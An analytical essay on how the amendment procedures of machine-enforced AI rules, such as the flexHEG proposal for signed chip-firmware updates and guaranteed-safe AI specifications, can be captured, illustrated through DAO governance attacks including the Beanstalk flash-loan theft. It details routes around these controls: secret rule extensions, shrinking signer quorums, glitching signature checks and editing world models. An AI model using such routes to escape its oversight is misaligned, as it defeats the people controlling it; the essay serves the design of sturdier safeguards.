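# Capture of the amendment procedure in machine-enforced AI agreements

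## What an enforced AI specification is and how its rules are changed

An enforced AI specification states what an AI system may do, and a machine checks or imposes it, so compliance does not depend on goodwill or the courts. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI agent for bioengineering that has to establish, for any genetic sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a conservative bound. Suppose that several laboratories and a health ministry agree on such a bound, and that the DNA synthesizer makes only sequences passed by a verifier, a program that checks the agent's output against the rule. A laboratory that wants a forbidden sequence can try to trick the verifier, tamper with the synthesizer, or get the bound raised. If the bound is raised, the verifier passes the sequence while working as intended, and the logs contain no violation.

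The amendment channel of an enforced specification includes every route by which someone can change the specification or anything that determines its meaning. The parties to an agreement need this channel because rules contain mistakes and the world changes. They also need some assurance that no party can use it alone to loosen the rules they all agreed to.

### The guaranteed-safe AI framework

Dalrymple and colleagues, who include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, generalized the idea of a machine-checked AI system. They trace the separate parts of the architecture back to a 1961 problem-solving program and do not present it as new. They argue that testing can find failures but cannot show that none remain. Testers spent months on ChatGPT before its release, but users got around its safeguards within a day.

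They want a quantitative guarantee instead, produced by three components together. The world model formally describes the system's surroundings and how its actions affect them; for the DNA agent, it relates molecular structure to disease. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks whether the system meets the specification under the world model and issues a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of failure, that outsiders can inspect.

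An appendix to the paper makes this exact. A policy *π* is the system's way of choosing actions, given what it has observed and done so far. A world model *m* gives, for each state of the world and each action, a set of probability distributions over what happens next (a set, since the designers may not know which distribution is right). A specification *ψ* assigns every pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1. The verifier *V* computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result lies in some permissible set, which we can call *P*. The enforcer therefore accepts the systems in

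*A* = { *π* : *V*(*π*, *m*) lies in *P* }

The developer supplies *π*. People also chose *m*, *ψ*, *V* and *P*, and anyone who can edit any of these four can change *A* without modifying the AI system. Edits to the world model are the hardest to notice because the text of the rule stays the same.

Stronger proofs do not remove this dependence. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves a guarantee for PocketFlow, a small software framework through which AI agents act on other systems. The proof allows the AI to emit any action that its interface can express, however hostile, and a proof checker confirmed that the surrounding layer never lets a forbidden effect through. This removes the need to trust the model or its training, but one must still trust the policy and the definitions that connect it to the running code. Ammann similarly writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026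 thesis of a British public research programme on formal verification, that as proof search scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". If that is right, better verification makes the amendment channel a more attractive target, because little else is left to attack.

Dalrymple and colleagues would like the specification to include society's risk criteria, ideally chosen through collective deliberation. They think it could also be useful between parties that have little trust in each other, and compare it to nuclear treaties whose signatories can check one another's compliance. Such an international arrangement does not look close. Ammann judges timely consensus on a verified "gatekeeper" for AI less likely than when the programme began, and lists how stakeholders should bargain over specifications as an open problem. But individual companies can already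 buy machine-enforced rules for their AI agents. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a gateway that sits between an agent and its tools and blocks every call unless a written policy permits it.

### Weakening

An amendment is a weakening if the enforcer afterwards accepts some system or action it would have refused before. In the notation above, *A′*, the set accepted after the change, contains something that *A* does not.

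The wording of a change is a poor guide to whether it makes a policy stricter or more permissive. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a shop whose policy lets an agent give bulk discounts on orders of 50 items or more, unless the order includes limited-edition products. An editor then adds a condition to the exception, so that it applies only to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. The exception now covers fewer cases, so an order for 73 limited-edition items gets a discount that the old policy blocked, even though the added condition makes the new text look stricter. AWS's analysis tool turns both versions into logical formulas, has a solver compare them over every possible request, and reports that the new one is more permissive.

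AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* lists the tool's four possible verdicts as equivalent, more permissive, less permissive and incomparable. Incomparable means that each version allows some requests that the other refuses, and many amendments to safety rules are probably of this kind. Suppose the parties to the DNA agreement halve the risk bound and, in the same amendment, exempt accredited vaccine makers from screening. Most customers would then face a stricter test, but a few would face none, so the amendment is still a weakening under the definition above. If the definition instead netted the two effects against each other, anyone could get a loosening adopted by attaching it to a larger tightening.

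A solver can compare these policies in large part because Cedar, the language they are written in, leaves out loops and stateful operations. A specification in the sense of Dalrymple and colleagues ranges over AI policies and a model of the outside world, and it is far from clear that any tool could compute the difference between *A′* and *A* there. Parties might have to settle for running the old and new rules on a fixed collection of test systems, which can reveal a weakening but cannot rule one out. A check also has to be binding, but AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* describes an optional one, which tells editors of access rules whether their new version grants access that the old one did not.

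### Capture

Capture means gaining the power to pass amendments alone when the parties designed their procedure to prevent this. It concerns who can make a change, whereas weakening concerns what the change does, and one often happens without the other. If all the parties vote to relax the bound because it blocks a harmless vaccine sequence, they have weakened the rule by lawful amendment, without capture. A laboratory that quietly gains the power to rewrite the bound by itself has captured the amendment procedure, even if it never uses that power.

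Breaking the enforcer leaves the rule in place, but the rule no longer controls what happens. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have got into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the underlying hardware. If the rules themselves are faulty, the machine enforces something their writers did not intend. The standard example is The DAO, an early investment fund that ran on votes and program code. It lost $50 million in cryptocurrency soon after its launch, as Sharma, Kwon and colleagues (2023) recount in *Unpacking How Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs) Work in Practice*. The thief used a flaw in the code that paid out money and did not need to change any rule.

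Faulty amendment rules and capture are not always separate problems. In *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) reviewed 28 recorded attacks on decentralized autonomous organizations and judged that a different governance mechanism would have prevented 16. Ten of these were attempts to acquire enough votes. The other six exploited bugs in the program that ran the voting, so a fault in the amendment rules led directly to capture.

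A harder dispute concerns what the parties "designed their procedure to deny". A machine enforces only the letter of the procedure. Someone who buys most of the votes on an open market and then rewrites the rules has done everything the code requires, and can argue that people who put votes on sale have accepted any buyer. That argument has some force for an investment club, but much less for a safety agreement whose parties adopted voting so that no single party would decide.

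### Contracts, proxies and keys

Most of the evidence about capture comes from blockchains, because programs there automatically carry out amendments to other programs, with a great deal of money at stake. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. A smart contract is a program on that ledger that can hold funds and runs when someone sends it a transaction. Nobody can alter its code once it is deployed.

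Programmers who want to fix or improve a contract get around this with a proxy. As Ebrahimi, Adams and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum*, users deal with a proxy contract, which holds the funds and records but has almost no logic of its own. It forwards each call to a second contract, the logic contract, whose address it stores and whose code runs on the proxy's storage. To upgrade the system, a developer deploys a new logic contract and overwrites the stored address. Users keep using the same proxy and may not notice the change. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that 14.2 percent of roughly 50 million contracts on the Ethereum blockchain up to September 2022 were proxies, and that 32.2 percent of those proxies allowed upgrades of this kind.

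Whoever has permission to write one entry in the proxy's storage controls such a system. One person with one cryptographic key may hold that permission. More cautious designers use k-of-n approval, also called multisignature, in which at least k of n named key holders must sign each change. A higher k makes capture harder but also makes deadlock more likely.

The permission to change the rules can also belong to a group that votes. A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) is a body whose votes change programs and move funds on a blockchain. Its members vote with governance tokens, tradable units that carry votes, so larger holders have more say and anybody can buy influence, often anonymously.

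### One amendment from proposal to execution

Pahari and colleagues read the governance contracts of 48 DAOs with large treasuries. Their findings let readers follow a routine change, such as when the members of a lending DAO want new code for setting interest rates.

A developer deploys the new logic contract, which does nothing yet. A token holder then submits a proposal, which is code that instructs the proxy to adopt the new contract's address. The holder normally needs a minimum amount of voting power to submit a proposal, and in most cases others can cancel it if the holder's voting power drops below that minimum before the change takes effect. *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* (2023) notes that many users cannot read the code they are about to vote on.

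Eleven of the DAOs delay voting on a new proposal by one to seven days, which gives members time to organize. Eight have no delay, so an attacker could buy tokens and open a vote before anyone could react. A proposal passes if supporters outnumber opponents and the votes in favor reach the quorum, the minimum needed for the proposal to be valid. Some DAOs require more, such as Aave, a large lending protocol, where supporters must lead by 80,000 votes.

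When voting closes, anyone can call the function that checks the tally. If the tally meets the rules, the proposal usually moves into a timelock, a compulsory delay before an approved change takes effect. The delay is one to three days in the DAOs that have a timelock, but nine of the DAOs that vote on the blockchain have none. The timelock gives people with money in the protocol an exit window, in which they can withdraw before the new code applies to them. It also gives time to a veto holder, who can cancel an approved change but cannot make one. Eleven of the DAOs that vote on the blockchain have given this power to some address, typically a multisignature wallet. At Venus, another DAO, the veto holder cancelled a proposal to take control of the treasury, although most of the votes cast had supported it.

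If no one cancels, anyone can trigger execution. Execution changes the address stored in the proxy, so the next user's call runs the new code. A malicious proposal that satisfies the rules passes through the same steps, and the contract contains no check that distinguishes it from a legitimate one.

In half of the 48 DAOs, members instead vote for free on an outside service called Snapshot, and in nearly every case a multisignature group then carries out the result. The vote does not bind the signers, who can refuse to execute a proposal that passed. This is a useful safeguard, but the signers could also use their keys to execute something that nobody voted on.

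### The cheapest route

That last arrangement illustrates a general problem, which arises whenever any one of several routes is enough to change a rule set. Let *cᵢ* measure how hard route *i* is to capture, counting money, time and the risk of discovery. A rule that all the routes can change is no harder to defeat than the route with the smallest *cᵢ* is to capture, however strong the others are. For example, if changing a safety rule takes 90 percent of the votes, but two key holders out of three can replace the program that counts them, an attacker needs only two keys, and raising the threshold to 95 percent adds no protection.

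The argument also covers routes to changing the amendment rules themselves. If a simple majority can repeal a supermajority requirement, it can then pass any change the requirement would have blocked. The same applies to the quorum, the length of the timelock and the list of key holders. Because *A* depends on the world model and the verifier as much as on the specification, whoever maintains either of them also has a route to changing *A*, even if nobody calls that work governance.

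The cost of changing an AI agreement's rules differs from party to party. An outsider might have to spend millions to capture a channel for changing rules that the company running the servers can edit for free. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) advertises that a customer's security, compliance and operations teams can set an agent's rules without modifying its code. That is a sensible division of labour within one firm. Between rival firms, or between a firm and a regulator, it would give the party the rules were supposed to bind the cheapest way to change them.

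Several working DAOs have more than one way to pass a change. Lido, which manages cryptocurrency deposits, has an ordinary procedure in which a change needs a quorum of support, and a faster one, Easy Track, in which a change passes unless enough members vote against it. Only designated proposers can use the faster kind of procedure, so an attacker would have to control one of them and then rely on other members not paying attention. Frax, a DAO behind a digital currency, also has two procedures. Pahari and colleagues also describe safeguards that do not raise the cost of an attack. For example, Uniswap, Aave and Gitcoin poll their members before a formal vote, but only by custom, and a proposer can skip the poll and still win.

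A second route can weaken only the rules it can change, so a fast procedure limited to routine payments leaves the safety rules as well protected as before, provided that it cannot widen its own limits. If a change must instead pass several safeguards in sequence, an attacker has to get through all of them, though a safeguard that depends on someone's attention may take no effort to pass. Yuan Finance had a veto holder, who did not cancel the malicious proposal that succeeded there. In practice, organizations tend to add alternative routes, because those that have lived through a crisis want an emergency route, a faster way to change or halt the system that skips some of the ordinary safeguards.

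### A channel closed too tightly

One way to avoid the risks of having routes for changing the rules is to have none. A smart contract without a proxy or any other means of upgrade comes close to this, but *DeFeed* (2025), a paper on blockchain data for connected vehicles, notes that when someone finds a vulnerability in such a contract, no one can patch it, and users' funds stay exposed.

Freezing the rules probably does more harm in AI systems, because the world those rules refer to changes. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers who get used to autonomous cars and start to drive more aggressively around them, which may invalidate an earlier safety assessment. Similarly, a DNA agreement that could not be amended would keep approving a pathogen that nobody knew about when the parties signed. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the world model is wrong with probability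 at most *ε* at each step, a specification proved over *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a thousand steps, that lower bound is about 37 percent. The specification can also be wrong, since what its drafters wrote usually differs somewhat from what they meant, and a capable system under pressure to perform tends to find the difference.

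As a compromise, the parties could be allowed to tighten rules quickly but loosen them only slowly, which would deal with the new pathogen. This requires a dependable way to tell which amendments only tighten. That is hard when an amendment tightens some restrictions and loosens others. Even pure tightening can do harm. A rule that blocks every sequence also stops vaccine research, and Dalrymple and colleagues warn that cutting off a self-driving car's controller while the car is moving is unsafe unless a trustworthy backup can take over.

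## Signed rule updates for AI chips

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, is a proposal to build an amendable rule set into AI chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) develops it from an idea of David Dalrymple, first author on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. A tamper-proof enclosure would seal each AI chip in with a guarantee processor, a smaller chip that can inspect the data and instructions passing between the AI chip and the outside world. Breaking into the enclosure would erase the device's secret keys and could also destroy the AI chip.

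The guarantee processor can produce signed evidence about past work, for instance that a model's training stayed below a given amount of computation. It can also enforce rules by blocking forbidden computations. The rules are part of its firmware, the low-level software it runs, so amending them means installing new firmware. Petrie and colleagues leave open who should have the power to amend the rules, and the candidates range from the chip's owner to a quorum of states.

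If several states must sign each update, no state can suddenly leave the agreement by rewriting the rules on its own chips. A state that manufactures chips could still leave gradually by making chips without the mechanism, but the others would have time to react.

### The update check

A digital signature relies on a pair of matching keys. The signer uses a private key to sign a file, and anyone with the public key can check the result. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the second of three companion reports, give pseudocode for a k-of-n check. The function takes the new firmware file, a list of signatures with the signers' names, a table of authorized signers and their public keys, and the required number *k*. It then works as follows:

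1. It computes a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one bit.
2. It starts an empty set of valid signers.
3. For each signature, it skips the entry if the name is missing from the table or already in the set.
4. Otherwise it tests the signature against the hash with that signer's public key, and adds the name to the set if the test succeeds.
5. As soon as the set contains *k* names, it returns true. If the list runs out first, it returns false.

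A result of true means that *k* listed signers approved this exact file. The function does not check the file's version number, so it still accepts old firmware that once collected enough signatures, and an owner could use that firmware to bring back last year's looser rules. Petrie and Aarne handle this elsewhere in the device with rollback protection, which rejects firmware whose version number is too low.

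The function does not track time either. Signatures never expire, and signers cannot withdraw them. If an update needs three signatures and gets two in January, a third in December completes it, even if the first two states have since changed their minds. There is also no waiting period like the timelock in many DAOs, so nobody has time to object once the last signature arrives.

The function counts names, so a government that controls two of them counts twice. It also cannot check whether the signers understood what they approved. They sign a hash of machine code, and a state's signature is equally valid if the state never read the code or if it read source code that does not match. The open design that Petrie and Aarne want would let experts inspect the code but would not require anyone to do so.

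Both *k* and the table of signers are inputs, so the device has to store them. Petrie and Aarne note that an update may change the list of signers or replace the checking logic. In the talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) asks for "a quorum to change the quorum", so that a scheme begun by one country or a few can become multilateral without new hardware. Signers can also use this power to shrink the group. Suppose four of five states must sign. Four of them can remove the fifth and require three signatures from the remaining four. Three can then remove the fourth and require two signatures, and two can remove the third, leaving two states in control of every chip, with valid signatures at each step. Requiring every signer's consent prevents this, because nobody can then remove a state without its own signature.

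An attacker with physical access might not need signatures. Petrie and Aarne describe attacks on existing chips in which a voltage glitch, timed to the signature check, makes the check pass when it should fail. The enclosure and the processor's defenses have to prevent such attacks.

### Unanimity, expiry and extension

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe a basic configuration that they consider simple and probably workable. Every member of a small group of approvers, likely major states or blocs, must sign each update. Each update expires after a period such as three months, and the chip then locks down unless its owner has installed a newer one. A smaller share of the approvers, such as a majority, can extend the current version's life.

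Unanimity is meant to prevent abuse, because a state can't use the rules for its own political ends without the signature of every rival. But a new restriction then has to wait for the approver least worried about the risk, and the more approvers there are, the less worried that one will usually be. Negotiations also take longer, while the technology keeps advancing.

Expiry dates are included because owners could otherwise refuse to install stricter rules. Aarne and Petrie consider a softer arrangement, in which owners prove which version they are running and face retaliation if it is out of date. If devices allow rollback, an owner can install the new version, prove it is running, and then secretly return to the old one. If devices forbid rollback, a state can wait until all the others have updated, leaving it the only one still able to do what the new rules prohibit. An expiry date limits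 how long it can wait.

Because approval must be unanimous and each version expires, though, every chip locks if the approvers cannot agree on the next version in time. A single approver can therefore demand concessions in return for its signature. The danger is greater if that approver has secretly found a way around the mechanism, because it could then refuse to sign and disable its rivals' chips while its own kept running.

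Extension removes this threat, since the other approvers can keep the current version in force. But repairing the flaw requires a new update, which the state that profits from the flaw must sign. If it refuses, the others can either extend the faulty version, which still binds their own chips, or let it expire and lose the use of those chips. Aarne and Petrie recognize that a cheating state could block changes in this way, and think the mere possibility might make enforced rule sets unacceptable to key states.

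Their simple model of two rival powers gives a sense of the stakes. Let keeping the agreement be worth 1 to each side and winning an AI race be worth *W*. Let *p* be the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and *q* the chance that whoever defects first would win it. Defection does not pay as long as

*W* × (1 − *p*) × *q* < 1

With *W* at 1.5 and *p* at 10 percent, the agreement holds if *q* is below about 74 percent. A state that can break the rules and also veto the repair has a higher *q* than one whose rivals can respond at once. Partly for this reason, Aarne and Petrie think an agreement to verify conduct, without enforced rules, would probably be more stable. In the model, losing the race is as bad as catastrophe, which they admit is unrealistic and may make defection look less tempting than it is.

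### Two approvers against a third

If one signature is enough to extend a version of the rules, a single approver can evade an update. Suppose all the approvers sign stricter rules after learning of a new risk. One of them can secretly extend the previous version and keep using it in some of its data centers, where the chips have no way to detect that newer rules exist.

Requiring more signatures makes this harder but makes a lockdown easier to threaten. If an extension needs *e* signatures from *n* approvers, a group of *e* can secretly keep the old rules alive, and a group of *n* − *e* + 1 can block any extension. The two numbers always add up to *n* + 1, so each signature added to the requirement protects against one attack at the expense of the other. With three approvers, the possibilities are:

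| Signatures needed to extend | Approvers needed to extend old rules secretly | Approvers needed to force a lockdown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |

Under majority extension, the middle row, any two of the three approvers (A, B and C) can extend the current version, but a new rule needs all three to sign, so C can veto it. A cannot shut down C's chips alone, because B and C can extend the current version together. But if A and B want a rule that C opposes, they can announce that they will not extend. C cannot extend alone, so it must sign the new rule or let its chips lock when the three months are up. If A and B act as a bloc, they have captured a procedure that was supposed to need the consent of all three.

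Carrying out the threat would lock A's and B's chips too, so it is more credible if they depend less on AI than C does. They may also be able to keep their own chips running. The basic configuration doesn't require them to publish an extension, so they could sign one, install it only in their own data centers and let C's chips lock. Aarne and Petrie point out that two approvers could make demands of the third, and that some people might welcome this leverage as a way to get more safety or a fairer sharing of benefits. But A and B could also use it to demand looser rules.

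Adding approvers makes both attacks harder. If there are five approvers and any three can grant an extension, each attack takes three conspirators, but an ordinary update then needs all five signatures.

Aarne and Petrie offer two further remedies for secret extensions. First, chips could prove remotely which version they have loaded. But a state could claim that some of its chips were lost in transit and run them in a hidden data center, and that claim would be hard to disprove. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The second remedy is to store each approver's private key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details of that system to further research.

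### Licences with a minimum version

Petrie and Aarne describe another way to force updates, in which a chip must regularly receive a signed licence that names the lowest firmware version allowed. The guarantee processor stops the chip if it has run too long without a licence, or if its firmware is older than the licence permits. An operator can deliver licences by any channel, including a one-way link into a data center with no internet connection. Licences must expire because the owner controls what reaches the device and, as Petrie and colleagues observe, could block an order to stop.

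This gives licence issuers a second route of control. They cannot write new rules, but they can halt chips by withholding licences or by naming a version that does not exist yet. If a licence from any one of several governments is enough, all of them must cooperate to halt a chip. If every government has to sign, any one of them can halt it.

Licence length also matters, because an owner with a three-month licence can ignore a new rule for up to three months, while very short licences burden operators. Dalrymple would like policies to be updatable perhaps every ten minutes, so that governments could respond to an AI catastrophe. At that speed, approvers would have little time to read what they sign, and the people bound by a change would have no exit window.

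### Guarding against rules that are too strict

The designers of flexHEG worry that the rules could become too restrictive as well as too weak. Petrie and Aarne justify k-of-n approval by arguing that no single actor should be able to impose excessive restrictions. Dalrymple wants owners to be able to trust that the hardware will block their computations only under openly disclosed policies. Several alternatives to the basic configuration are meant to limit what rule-makers can do to chip owners, but some of them make it harder to keep the rules safe.

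Under a supermajority system, member states vote and no single state has a veto. If a change needs *k* of *n* votes to pass, blocking it takes *n* − *k* + 1 votes (Aarne and Petrie write *n* − *k*, which is one short). If a state has fewer votes than that, the others could adopt a rule that slows down the type of chip or model it mainly uses. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to bargain for a blocking share, which would in effect make them approvers. States might accept a supermajority if they wanted a check on concentrated power and did not know which of them it would be used against.

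Another option is to set different thresholds for different kinds of update. Petrie and Aarne suggest a supermajority for whole-system updates and a smaller majority for changing a parameter within a fixed range. Suppose the parameter is the largest permitted training run, and the range lets it vary tenfold. The smaller majority can then raise the limit to the top of the range at any time, so the supermajority should approve the range only if it would accept the loosest value in it. A device can easily enforce this rule, since it only has to check that a number is within the range.

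A baseline rule set is a permanent fallback that applies when the current rules or licence expire. Petrie and colleagues compare it to a bill of rights because it would always allow some computation, such as work on clusters too small to be dangerous or on models that authorities have certified as safe. It would make a lockdown less disastrous, and perhaps make extensions unnecessary. It would also weaken the threat A and B can make against C, although C would still be unable to do frontier research during a lockdown.

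As with a smart contract that cannot be upgraded, nobody can reliably fix mistakes in a baseline, because a patch reaches only the devices whose owners cooperate. An authority may certify a model that looks safe but later turns out to be dangerous, and the certificate cannot be revoked. Petrie and colleagues also warn that states able to certify their own workloads could undermine the international rules. It is also hard to decide how much a baseline should allow, because a generous one leaves little to govern and a strict one gives owners little more protection than having no baseline.

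Parties could also adopt rules about future rules. Dalrymple wants updates to be able to permanently rule out some later policies, so that governments can credibly promise never to restrict certain things. Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone could write the most useful promises precisely enough. Their example is a ban on rule sets that favor or disadvantage particular states. A chip would have to check every new file against that ban.

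They consider a ratchet more feasible, under which the rules may only become more permissive. This needs hardly any machinery, because owners who are not forced to update will install only updates that give them new options. Owners need not fear that a later update will spy on them or cripple their chips, but the parties cannot add a restriction when they discover a new danger, or make owners install a security patch. Since substantive amendments can only weaken the rules, the initial rules have to be strict enough to last.

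Aarne and Petrie can imagine the ratchet working after a serious AI incident. Governments might prohibit all large computations on new chips and then allow specific kinds as evidence of their safety accumulates. Even then, better algorithms could eventually make computations below the original size limit dangerous, and the ratchet would prevent anyone from lowering the limit.

### Signed rules in Governable AI

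Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Governable AI*, use similar cryptography in a system that places a rule enforcement module between an AI and the machinery it controls, such as a car's steering and brakes. The module replaces or drops any command that breaks the rules. They assume that the AI has unlimited intelligence and intends to cause a catastrophe, but can attack only through software and networks.

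To change the rules, an official plugs a USB key into a signing terminal that stays offline. The terminal computes a hash of the new rules, and a chip in the USB key signs it with a private key that never leaves the chip. Anyone can then deliver the new rules and the signature to the module through any channel. The module computes the hash again, checks it against the signature with a built-in public key, and loads the rules only if the two match. Wang and colleagues suggest optionally requiring M of N officials to sign, for cases such as a vote by a parliamentary majority.

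Unlike Petrie and Aarne's function, the module also checks an update's version number. Wang and colleagues describe no expiry date for the rules, so old rules stay in force until someone delivers new ones. No signer can shut the system down by refusing to renew the rules, but whoever controls delivery can hold back a stricter rule indefinitely.

Wang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, every command reaching the machinery is acceptable. One assumption is that people can write adequate rules, and the paper leaves the completeness of those rules out of scope. The proof therefore does not protect against an official who knowingly signs bad rules.

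The design also allows the rules to be amended in other ways. A separate key signs the code of the enforcement module, so even if five legislators must sign every rule, a single developer's key could authorize a module that ignores their signatures. Requiring several signatures for the module too would prevent this. Changing the interpreter, which translates rules from near-natural language into a formal version, can also alter what the rules do without changing the signed text.

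In an experiment, the language model GPT-4o-mini planned routes across small maps. On 7 × 7 maps, it succeeded 10 percent of the time on its own. It succeeded every time when the module sent forbidden moves back for another attempt. The system also refused to load a rule file that the researchers had altered after signing it. These tests support the claim that the module enforces signed rules, but none of them involved a careless or dishonest signer.

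### Funding and prototypes by late 2026

Much of the published funding and engineering for flexHEGs concerns the hardware rather than the update procedure. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists $4.1 million in recommended grants, some of which might not go ahead. The largest sums were $1.34 million for two projects at Earendil and $1.23 million for Amodo Design. TamperSec was to receive $461,000, and three grants to university groups came to about $1 million. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, with a June 2025 deadline, offered a further $2 million to $10 million for a wider range of work, including an organization to build flexHEGs.

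By April 2025, according to Petrie and Aarne, a flexHEG prototype could measure a chip's power use at high resolution. Longview Philanthropy mentions an early prototype that estimates a chip's location from how quickly it answers a server. Both prototypes gather evidence about chips, which is much easier than enforcing a rule set that several states can amend.

Petrie and Aarne's plan for a working system would cost $10 million to $100 million. Its four projects cover the enclosure, the guarantee processor, a reliable log of computations and automated checks on that log. None covers how states would sign, extend or veto updates. Petrie and Aarne estimate that deployment could take two to four years if the mechanism is easy to integrate with existing hardware. If it has to be built into new chips, they expect 3.7 to 7.9 years to pass before those chips displace the older ones in frontier development.

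Some researchers are working on verification from outside the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) sketches a gateway that would record hashes of all traffic entering and leaving a data center, so the operator could later show that its declared work accounts for the traffic. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a system that needs no digital component trusted by both sides. These designs put no rule set on the chip for anyone to capture, but the parties would still need a procedure for revising what counts as a violation.

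## The Beanstalk theft of 2022 and emergency routes around the waiting period

Shared rules for AI chips are still only a plan, but attackers have already captured the rules of DAOs. On 17 April 2022, an attacker controlled Beanstalk, a DAO on the Ethereum blockchain, for a single transaction and used its amendment procedure to drain its funds.

Beanstalk issued the Bean, a token meant to stay at one dollar. Members who deposited Beans or certain related tokens in a common store, the Silo, received Stalk, which gave them votes. A successful proposal could change any part of the program.

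### The theft step by step

At an online town hall meeting that evening, Beanstalk's three founders described how the attack began. A few days earlier, an unknown account had deposited about 212,000 Beans, which earned it the 0.1 percent of all Stalk that a proposer needed. On 16 April it submitted two proposals. One would give $250,000 to Ukraine, and the other looked like an accidental duplicate. The founders found the submissions odd because their development team had known about every earlier proposal in advance, but they took no action. Stephens, in *Flash loan governance vulnerability*, adds that the hostile proposal pointed to an address that held no code yet, so voters had no code to review.

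Most proposals had to wait for the end of a full voting period. A function named emergencyCommit offered a faster route, and CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* lists its four checks:

1. The proposal has started, and nobody has executed it yet.
2. At least 24 hours have passed since its submission.
3. It has not expired.
4. At least two-thirds of all votes support it.

After waiting a day, the attacker had only the fourth check left to meet, and met it with a flash loan, which is borrowed and repaid within one transaction. *SoK* (Werner, Perez and colleagues, 2021) explains that the lender needs no collateral because a blockchain transaction either completes in full or changes nothing, so if the borrower fails to repay, the loan is cancelled too.

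In one transaction, the attacker borrowed about $1.04 billion in five digital currencies and exchanged it for tokens from trading pools on Curve, a currency exchange. Depositing these tokens in the Silo gave the attacker more than 78 percent of the votes. The attacker voted for the hostile proposal and called emergencyCommit, which counted the votes at that moment and ran the proposal's code, transferring the Silo's contents to the attacker. The attacker then redeemed these assets, repaid the loan, sent $250,000 to Ukraine, and kept 24,830 ether, Ethereum's own currency.

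The founders then used their owner keys to pause Beanstalk and remove the voting functions. The keys had always given them another way to change the program, but no person can respond to an attack that begins and ends in one transaction.

### The sums and the audit

Accounts of the theft give figures between $76 million and $182 million because they count different things. The highest figure, about $182 million, covers every token that CertiK lists as leaving the Silo, minus the attacker's own deposits. It values Beans and Curve pool tokens at a dollar each and ether at that day's price of $3,051. More than half of this was Beans, which lost most of their value once the pools were empty. The ether that the attacker kept was worth about $76 million. CertiK's figure of $112 million adds 36 million Beans at their old price. Beanstalk Farms, the development team, leaves Beans out of the $77 million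 it reports in its statement, *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022). The Bean's fall in price explains the gap between the sums lost and kept better than the loan repayments and trading costs that Stephens cites, because the borrowed billion was never part of the $182 million.

Two weeks before the theft, the auditing firm Omniscia (2022) finished reviewing Beanstalk's code and concluded that "no outstanding issues remain". After the theft, it said the exploited code "was introduced beyond our initial audits", according to TechTarget's *Cryptocurrency theft leaves Beanstalk Farms future in doubt*. The founders replied that emergencyCommit had been in the code since launch, including the version Omniscia examined. They said Omniscia was referring to the new kinds of deposit that later proposals had added and the attacker had used.

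Both sides may be right. The function was old, but CertiK traces the flaw to the two kinds of pool token, which anyone could obtain with a flash loan. It is unclear whether an attacker could have borrowed enough votes through the older kinds of deposit. If not, the members themselves weakened their amendment procedure when they voted to accept new kinds of deposit, without changing the voting rules.

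The Verge's *Beanstalk founders dismissed concerns about governance attacks before losing $182 million* quotes a February discussion about accepting more kinds of token. A member warned that the rules did not account for flash loans and asked whether an emergency body would be able to block attacks. The founders' account replied that manipulation was not a concern until people could trade Stalk. However, the attacker could get Stalk without buying it directly, by buying the tokens that earned it.

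### Which repair would have been enough

The theft depended on two of Beanstalk's rules. The program counted votes by the deposits held at the moment of execution, and the emergency route allowed voting and execution in the same transaction. Stephens notes that voting on the ordinary route closed before execution, so a deposit made just before execution added no votes.

Changing either feature would have stopped this attack. The less disruptive change is a vote snapshot, because Beanstalk could have kept its emergency route. A snapshot records everyone's voting power at a fixed time, and the program uses that record for the whole vote. In the governance code that OpenZeppelin publishes for other projects, the snapshot falls at the end of a block, the batch in which a blockchain processes transactions. By then a flash borrower has repaid the loan and no longer has the borrowed votes. A snapshot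 would not stop someone who owns two-thirds of the votes outright, or who acquires them and holds them until the snapshot.

Abolishing the emergency route would also have prevented the flash-loan attack, but every urgent fix would then have had to wait for a full vote. A compulsory delay after the vote is a less certain remedy. Beanstalk's 24-hour delay came before the vote, when the proposal had hardly any support. With a delay after the vote, members would have seen that a hostile proposal had passed, but they would still have needed a way to cancel it or a second count at the end of the delay. Otherwise the borrowed votes would still have counted after the loan was repaid.

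A higher threshold would have helped less. If every deposited dollar earns equal votes, a borrower who wants a share *s* of the total must deposit *s*/(1 − *s*) times what everyone else has deposited. Two-thirds of the votes requires twice everyone else's deposits, and 90 percent requires nine times. A 75 percent threshold would not have stopped this attacker, and the protection from any higher threshold depends on how much money lenders have available.

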